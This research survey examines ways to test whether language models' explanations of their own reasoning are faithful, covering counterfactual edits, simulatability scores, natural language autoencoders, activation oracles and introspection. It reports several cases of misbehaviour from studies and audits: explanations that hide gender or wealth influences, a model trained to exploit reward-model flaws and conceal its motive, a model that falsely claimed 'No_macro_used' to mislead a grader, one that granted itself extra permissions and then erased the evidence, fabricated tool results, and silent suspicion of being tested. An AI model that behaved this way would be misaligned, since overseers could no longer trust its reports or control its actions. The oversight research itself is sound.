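*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Qwen2.5 72B, which had to decide whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. In one, a teacher warns her students to be quiet in a museum, and the statement is that she wants them to enjoy the trip. The model answered "neither" with certainty. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", it answered "contradicts", and its explanation mentioned the exultant enjoyment. In the other, a man sweeps the ground while someone enters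 a building, and the statement is that the man is outdoors. Describing the building as "greyish" changed the model's answer from "neither" (99.8% probability) to "supports" (93.8%). The explanation mentioned only the sweeping, so a reader could not tell from it that "greyish" had affected the answer.

A model could get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole input in every explanation, since it would then mention every inserted word. Siegel and colleagues therefore also use a correlation:

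faithfulness = corr(E, I)

For each inserted word, I measures, from 0 to 1, how far the word shifted the probabilities of the model's answers. E is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. A model now scores well only if it mentions influential words more often than words with little influence.

The correlation also depends on how many of the inserted words change the model's answer, which has nothing to do with the explanations. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the words that change its answer and 20% of those that don't. If half the words change the answer, a simplified version of the measure gives 0.60. If only one word in 20 does, the same model gets 0.31. Siegel and colleagues avoid this by asking each model for both brief and detailed explanations and comparing the mention rate for words that change the answer with the rate for words that don't. The resulting score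 runs from 0.5, when the mentions carry no information, to 1.

The study tested 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5B to 72B parameters. Within each family, larger models were more faithful on every measure used. This is encouraging, but models imitating human explanations often did about as well as models of the same size trained to follow instructions. Perhaps larger models solve these problems more like people do, so a human-sounding explanation happens to be right. If so, the trend gives little reassurance about the cases an overseer most needs to know about, where a model's reasons differ from a person's.

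Inserting single words is also a crude test. If a text already contains a sufficient reason for an answer, adding another won't change the answer, even if the model uses the added reason. And an explanation that describes the inserted word as irrelevant still counts as mentioning it.

### Comparing what matters with what the model cites

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts instead of words. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

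To turn this into a score, they define two quantities for each concept C in a question x:

- *Causal effect*: how much the model's answers change when C changes. They measure this as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities after and before the edit, averaged over the alternative values of C. It is 0 if nothing changes.
- *Explanation-implied effect*: the probability that the model's explanations imply that C influenced the answer.

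The model's faithfulness on that question is the correlation between the two measures across all the question's concepts, from −1 to 1. GPT-4o lists the concepts, writes the edited questions and judges what each explanation implies. The researchers sample 50 responses to every version of a question and pool information across questions to make the estimates less noisy.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to say which man is generally incompetent, or that it can't tell.

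| Concept | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: implied effect | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: implied effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o scored −0.34. It nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed any reference to the men's wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had probably triggered caution the model learned in safety training.

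GPT-3.5's explanations almost never mentioned wealth, although wealth had a substantial effect on its answers (last row). It still scored 0.72, so a fairly high correlation can hide an important omission. Matton and colleagues rightly treat the pattern of errors as at least as important as the score.

On 30 questions about social bias, the average faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.30 for Claude and 0.34 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the models reliably. The individual cases are more useful. On a question about a patient who had collapsed, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which affected its answer more than anything else, but always mentioned her vital signs, which affected it much less.

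The method relies on GPT-4o, which sometimes makes mistakes. It also changes concepts one at a time, so it can fail when they are correlated. Mayne and colleagues report that it produced patient records that made no medical sense when they applied it to breast cancer data.

### Helping an observer predict the model

*Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs. Mayne and colleagues show an observer a question, the model's answer and a closely related question, and ask how the model will answer the related one. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it. If A is the observer's accuracy, their measure is:

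Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

Suppose explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%. The gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 0.33, meaning the explanations removed a third of the observer's errors. A rise from 50% to 60% would give only 0.20. A negative value means the explanations made the observer's predictions worse.

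Madsen and colleagues complain that observers may predict a model's answers from general knowledge instead of from what it wrote. Subtracting the observers' accuracy without explanations partly addresses this. The related question also has to be close to the original. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. This explanation won't help anyone predict how the model compares a pea with a dollar bill unless they know what weight it would give the bill.

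Mayne and colleagues took 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Both questions in a pair usually came from real records, and they differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Five other language models acted as observers.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models and found that every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and prediction accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, and Mayne and colleagues estimated that the highest score possible for it was 77.8%,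 so inconsistency explains less than half of its shortfall from 100%.

They also replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table gives the NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Its own explanations | Explanations by other models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
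| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models' own explanations were more useful than those from other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Given the question and the answer, another capable model can therefore work out most of what makes these explanations useful. A high NSG is thus weak evidence that a model has observed its own reasoning, though its explanations may still be correct. In a summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues note that even the small advantage could come from facts that models learned about themselves in training.

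The explanation led all five observers to the wrong answer in between 5% and 15% of the predictions, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could carry straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, explaining that it would not take active measures when equal numbers were at risk. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

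Misleading explanations don't always involve a sensitive characteristic. They were more common in predictions of people's incomes when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts, and are not hiding a bias.

### Changing the description but not the task

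The tests so far check whether an account changes when it should, but Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, looks for accounts that change when they should stay the same. An agent had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time with a new demand. With every action, the agent had to describe its state in a few words and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7. It could also call a tool that supposedly reset its "internal processing state" and relieved "strain", but only returned a message that the reset was complete.

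After using the tool, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. In one run, Gemini went from "stuck" with a rating of 6 to "ready to continue" with a rating of 4. None of the study's 200 runs completed the task.

The agents chose when to call the tool, so their ratings might have been at a peak and about to fall anyway. Szeider therefore gave other agents a tool that only reported the system's status. Opus 4.5's ratings didn't change after it used this tool, but fell by 1.48 after the reset. For GPT-5.1 the two tools did not differ significantly, perhaps because its ratings were already low. The claim that all four models failed is therefore less secure for GPT-5.1. The reset tool's description was enough to produce the whole effect, even when the tool returned a plainer message. Telling the agents to ignore such language and rate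 only their progress didn't stop the drop in Gemini or Grok, while Opus stopped using the tool.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The ratings may not reflect any internal state, or the description may have changed a real state that the agents then reported correctly, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. We can't tell which is right from behaviour alone. If the second is right, agents could report their states faithfully and still fail the test, so the test is better at showing what a report is useful for than whether it is faithful. For example, an agent's statement that it is ready to continue is poor evidence that its task is going well.

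### Consistency is not faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with each other. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate processes that happen to agree.

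Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely claimed to have carried the 1 when doing addition. A simulatability test on sums that Haiku gets right would not expose this error, because an observer who believed the claim would still predict Haiku's answers correctly.

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran eight existing tests on 11 models and found that the results disagreed widely. On one task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. The tests needn't all agree, because some examine chains of thought and others examine explanations written after the answer, but the pass rates on the five chain-of-thought tests alone ranged from 1% to 58%. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on two of those five and 0% on the other three. Its answer hardly ever changed when the researchers altered the text, which two of the tests count as a pass and the other three count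 as a failure.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. This can reveal that the explanation relies on different parts of the input than the answer does. However, they acknowledge that CC-SHAP, too, measures only consistency, and they conclude that faithfulness can't be judged without looking inside the model.

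They are right about claims of *method*, such as carrying the 1, but they seem too pessimistic about claims of *influence*. When swapping two candidates' genders changes which one GPT-3.5 prefers, gender has affected its choice. The researchers established this causal fact by experiment, without examining any activations. An explanation that implies gender played no part is therefore unfaithful, not just inconsistent.

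The experiments themselves may be unreliable, though. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests suit language models badly, because they rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified:

- *Models that reason in the same way give the same answers, and vice versa.* But one language model can answer the same question differently on different runs.
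- *A model reasons similarly about similar inputs if it gives similar answers.* But removing a comma can change a model's answer, so an edit may have an effect that has nothing to do with its meaning.
- *Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.* But a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. It may still call a review positive after researchers have removed every word that expresses an opinion.

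Researchers can deal with some of these problems. Matton and colleagues sample many responses, and Mayne and colleagues use real records and estimate the effect of randomness. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that if a model's answer stays the same when the words it called decisive are removed, that is evidence against its explanation. Sensitivity to wording is harder to handle. "Greyish" may have changed Qwen's answer just by disturbing the sentence, and it would be odd to expect an explanation to mention that. To check, researchers could insert other harmless words in the same place and count an explanation as unfaithful only if "greyish" had a larger effect.

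In their position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues go too far in claiming that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs, because the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could partly report weights that the researchers had picked at random. Herrewijnen and colleagues mainly propose judging explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. But they also concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so researchers would have to test for faithfulness as well.

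### Is it enough to predict the model?

Mayne and colleagues reply, in effect, that people mainly want an explanation so that they can predict how the model will behave in other cases. By this standard, Haiku's account of carrying is harmless until someone uses it to predict Haiku's mistakes, because a model that estimates will probably get different sums wrong from one that carries. Mayne and colleagues also expect models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Explanations will then help produce the answer less often, and it will matter more whether they describe that reasoning accurately.

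This is a good reason to measure predictive value, but how well the measurement works depends on which related questions the researchers choose. For the coding agent that claims to be repairing the leap-year bug but is really trying to pass the test, the two goals usually lead to the same edit, so its account would help an observer predict its work and would score well. If the questions include few cases where the goals lead to different edits, the error will barely lower the average score.

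Even in ordinary use, NSG varies widely with the choice of questions. Averaged over all 18 models, it was 42.8% for questions about diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG describes the average case, and that the models in their experiments had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

Their main experiments also cover only choices between two answers, and they describe extending the measure to free text as an open problem. Testing an agent's account of its plan would require that extension. Researchers would have to decide when a predicted course of action matches the real one, which is hard because people often disagree even about whether an agent has kept to its own plan.

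## How can an account be checked against the model's activations?

Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely said it had carried the 1 in an addition problem. Lindsey and colleagues had to trace the features the model used to compute the sum to discover this. To check many explanations, researchers need a method that takes ordinary sentences and looks for their content in the model's activations.

### Finding an explanation's concepts in the activations

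Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, propose a method with three steps:

1. A second model lists the concepts that the explanation presents as reasons for the answer.
2. The researchers look for each concept in the activations behind the answer, or remove it from them and see whether the answer changes.
3. The explanation's score is the share of its concepts that pass.

Their main example is a question that takes two steps, or hops: "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed the movie Persona is". The first hop goes from the film to Ingmar Bergman, and the second to Sweden. If the model answers "Sweden" and explains that Bergman directed the film, the researchers look for Bergman in its activations. They take activations from the end of the film's title, where earlier work had located the result of the first hop, and use a tool called Patchscopes to insert each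 one into a separate prompt so that a model puts it into words. The explanation passes if Bergman's name appears in any of the resulting descriptions.

The table shows how often explanations passed on one set of two-hop questions.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanations that passed, correct answers | Explanations that passed, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
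| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

Patchscopes found the right intermediate name in the models' activations for only 48% to 65% of correct answers. Bhan and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes goes directly from the film to the country. An explanation that mentions Bergman would then be correct about the film but misdescribe how the model got its answer. But Patchscopes may have missed the name in some cases, so failing to find it doesn't prove that the model skipped that step.

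A passed check is also ambiguous, because a model can represent Bergman without using that representation to produce its answer. Bhan and colleagues therefore intervene on the model's activations in a second task, classifying news articles or legal clauses by topic. They find a direction for each concept by subtracting the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. They then remove more and more of that direction and record the probability of the model's answer. If the probability doesn't change significantly, they treat the concept as having no influence on the answer.

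When the models answered correctly, Gemma 2 9B's explanations scored 96.0% on news and 56.0% on legal clauses, while Mistral's scored 86.6% on news and 94.8% on legal clauses. Some unfaithful explanations cited business concepts for an article that the model had classified as world news.

This second test gives evidence of influence, but only for concepts that the explanation mentions. An explanation that names one real influence and leaves out five others gets a perfect score. NeuroFaith can therefore detect invented influences, but it misses the omissions that tests with planted hints mostly reveal.

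### Do deciding and reporting use the same parts of the model?

An explanation could name a real influence by luck. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* therefore requires an explanation to be *grounded* as well as accurate, meaning that the process described must help cause the explanation. If an explanation is grounded, the parts of the network that affect the decision should also affect the explanation.

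The test uses the 32B model that learned characters' random preferences. This model chose well early in training but reported its weights well only later. The researchers froze a copy from each stage and trained a small adapter on each copy for the same new character. They built 32 such pairs. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one based on the later copy reported its weights accurately.

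They then switched each adapter on gradually and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the output, once for decisions and once for reports. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones (1 would mean the same pattern). In the accurate reporters, both tasks depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reports also depended most on layer 38, but decisions depended most on layer 49.

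These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened. They ranked an adapter's parts by importance for one task, kept only the top ones, and tested the adapter on the other task. In the accurate reporters, recovering a given share of the adapter's effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts.

This test has the advantage that nobody has to understand the report, so it would work even on one in an unfamiliar language. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the test can distinguish the groups but can't judge an individual model. Every accurate reporter was also built on the later copy, so some of the difference could come from the extra training rather than from accurate reporting. A report of five numerical weights is also very different from an agent's account of its plan.

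### Translating activations into text

Both methods need an account or a task to start from. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) starts from the activation and produces a description of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

- The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
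- The *reconstructor* reads only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from.

Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, then, averaged over many activations:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

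variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The finished NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

A copy of the model that hasn't been trained to read activations writes nonsense when given one in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at a random point and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this stage alone, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

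The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm start helps keep the text readable.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even English. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up. The two models could also develop a private code within readable sentences. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

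### Editing a description to change the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the "rabbit" plan that an NLA had described in Claude Opus 4.6 affected the carrot couplet. They edited the NLA's description of the newline activation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and steered Opus with the difference at the newline. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

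The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the edit changed the ending without giving the model a good new plan. Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", steering may just have made that word more likely everywhere.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but put a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered Opus with the difference between the two versions at a single token of the prompt. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering in a random direction. The edit contained no number that could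 have prompted this, so the description had probably captured something that affected the choice. However, the behaviour was fragile and doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

### Suspicions that the model kept to itself

Developers test models in simulated situations before release, and the results are less informative if the model realises it is being tested. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

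To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that 16% of responses met this criterion in tests for destructive actions while coding, where Opus never voiced suspicion. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

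Nobody can look up what the model believed, so there is no ground truth for these figures. The researchers instead changed conditions that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measurement changed as expected. It fell when they steered the model away from its representation of being tested and rose when they steered it toward that representation. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, such as by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Some of the differences between prompts were small enough to be noise.

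This is good evidence that the measurement changes in the right direction, but the exact percentages mean little. Sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise them. In the blackmail scenario, the measurement found less awareness than Opus expressed openly, because the randomly sampled tokens mostly missed the short passage where Opus expressed it.

Some of the counted descriptions may also reflect something weaker than a suspicion of being tested. One from SWE-bench was "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise a famous benchmark's format without concluding that anyone is testing it. The verbalizer is itself a copy of Opus, so it might have recognised the format from the content of the activation even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer can make its own inferences, though they expect it to make fewer than a model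 that sees the whole conversation.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motivation

In another test, the researchers did know the right answer. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal why it was behaving that way.

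An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To win, the agent had to discover that the model's odd habits came from knowledge of the flaws. With an NLA but no access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found descriptions of this as an instance of a known bias in reward models. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect the habits to a motive, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. The adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained had failed to make this connection on a different model with 52 habits.

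Most audits failed, but a success rate of 12% to 15% is useful to a company that can run many of them. The NLAs' output also depended on the layer. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network produced text about reward models, while NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text about particular biases but not about what they had in common. Auditors did well without an NLA when they could search the documents about the invented study.

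The result also does not show where the information came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the trained model, so its own parameters contained the invented study. It may have detected the chocolate and supplied the motive from those parameters. An explanation produced this way would be just as useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model learned in training, but it would be weaker evidence that the motive was active when the model wrote the recipe.

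### How much of the text is false?

NLA descriptions often contain confabulated details. For a passage on Korean royal records, one description mentioned a historical source that the passage never cites. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. They therefore read descriptions for repeated themes and confirm anything important by other means.

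In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. For a sentence giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description contained three different incorrect names.

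An unsupported claim may still be true, because readers can't use the text to confirm a claim about what the model is thinking. The same descriptions also contained a lot of real information. Given only a description, a judge model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

The two groups report different effects of further training. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. They could limit the increase by having the reconstructor remove noise from an activation instead of predicting the activation directly, which rewards kinds of information that the usual loss does not reward.

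In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to make descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims, using a judge that compared each description with the text. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. Doing it only briefly at the end made the checkable claims more accurate, with little loss elsewhere. They also found that long training can make descriptions less useful. For example, mentions of plausible methods for solving maths problems became more common early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving.

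The computation these tools require limits how widely developers can use them. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Developers must choose which parts of a long agent run to examine, so they may miss the important one. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations over a stretch of text before describing them. This worked for states that last, but it blurred anything that appeared at only one or two tokens.

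### Identifying an activation without describing it

A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description can still be incorrect, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Suppose the verbalizer always names the wrong Korean king, but a different wrong king for each dynasty. The reconstructor could learn which king goes with which dynasty and reproduce every activation, while a human reader would believe something false each time.

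*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that if someone consistently swaps the meanings of the words in every description, and the reconstructor undoes the swap, every reconstruction score stays the same. So even the highest reconstruction score can't guarantee that the descriptions are true when read at face value.

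The proof shows only what is possible, so Denamganaï also tested two released NLAs. For each conversation, a model wrote one true account and several false ones that changed one or two details. A judge model then tried to pick the true account using either the transcript or the NLA's descriptions. On a scale where 0% is the judge's result with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect, the judge scored 92% to 100% with the transcript. With the descriptions, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. They conveyed the topic, but few of the details needed to tell a true account from a slightly false one.

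An NLA that reliably conveys the topic of a plan could still fail to distinguish "the agent is editing a date function to fix leap years" from "the agent is editing a date function to pass a test", because the two share nearly all their content. However, both released NLAs are for fairly small models, and Anthropic's own may do better.

### Asking an activation a question

A simpler alternative is to train a model, called an *activation oracle*, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). In the paper's main example, a model has learned to lead users towards a secret word, "tree", without saying it. Given that model's activations, the oracle reveals both the aim and the word.

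A researcher can ask an oracle about a specific subject, which an NLA's description may never mention. But the oracle may make up an answer based on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift accuracy by about 10%. When they asked one why a model had answered a query about electronic locks as it did, the oracle gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names. An NLA gets no question, so a mention of a test or a grader in its description is better evidence than the same mention in an oracle's answer.

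Good answers from an oracle can also be misleading. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. An outside reader could give the same answer from the transcript. Oracles can do badly when the text doesn't contain the answer. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle used the activations just before a response to predict whether a model would answer A or B. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

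### Checking a stated reason

Most successes so far in checking accounts against activations concern what a model knew or suspected. An account of a plan or an answer also includes causal claims, and current tools are much weaker at checking those.

*Would this change your answer?* tested this on ordinary behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, and stated the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the two parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. A predictor model saw transcripts like this one and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. NLAs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed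 the behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result when they tested whether a description could reveal that a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B's wrong answer. Performance improved early in training, then stopped improving despite more training and changes to the design. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï, however, found that a simple probe could detect from the activations of both models that a hint had caused the answer, although the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. At least in those models, the activations contained information that the descriptions omitted.

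One reason may be that an NLA describes a single state, whereas a cause is a relation between states. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao tried instead to describe the change between a model's first and last layers. In an audit of 100 descriptions, only 20 both made a plausible prediction and correctly stated which tokens the layers had made more or less likely. This was a first attempt on a 0.5B-parameter model, so it doesn't show how well the idea could work.

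NLAs are better at detecting when a model internally represents its account as false. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where the model made up a result and didn't say so. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases like "mock license records". The method wrongly flagged about 1% of honest transcripts, but its success rate varied a lot between training runs.

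Anthropic's audits contain similar comparisons. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and put "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The script itself showed that this was false, but the NLA descriptions suggested a motive, which was to mislead a grader the model had never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing summarise another case from the model's system card, in which an early version gave itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 also cites interpretability analyses as evidence that the model knows its occasional destructive actions are wrong while it takes them.

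Researchers picked these cases because something already looked suspicious, so the cases can't show how often a model's stated reasons don't match its activations. A motive that appears only in an NLA description needs support from another method.

One case does have such support, from a separate trace of the model's features. A user asked Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would assume that 491 came from the tool. The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had calculated 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. The trace confirmed this, showing features for a number ending in 91 while Opus was still reading the question. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente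 and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

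## Does a model know anything about itself that an outsider could not infer?

Descriptions of activations take a lot of work to produce and are often wrong, and only people with access to the model's internals can make them. If a model could read its own activations and report them, anyone could ask it. But a correct report doesn't show that the model read its activations, because it may have inferred its reasons from the transcript, like the coding agent that rereads its leap-year fix. Researchers therefore compare a model's answers about itself with those of an outside model given the same evidence. If the outside model does as well, the self-report may also be an inference, and a user learns nothing from it that they couldn't have learned from the outside model.

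### Two definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan count Gemini's correct guess at its own sampling temperature as introspection, because their definition requires only a causal link between an internal state and an accurate report of it.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that an internal state can cause a correct report about itself without introspection. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. Their body temperature caused the correct answer, but this isn't introspection, because anyone could have read the thermometer. The paper proposes that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could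 use with the same amount of computation or less.

They also repeated the temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models. Each model wrote a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether its own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They did no better than chance when judging each other's sentences, and were no more accurate about their own.

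The models were evidently guessing the temperature from style, but temperature is a poor test of privileged access. It affects the activations only through the sampled tokens, which any reader can see. A plan could be a better test, because the activations may represent it before the model writes anything.

Under the stricter definition, a report could stop counting as introspection just because someone invented a probe that needs less compute, even though the model had not changed. That is odd, but the definition is still the more useful one for deciding whether to ask the model at all.

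### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their response to a given prompt. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8% of the time.

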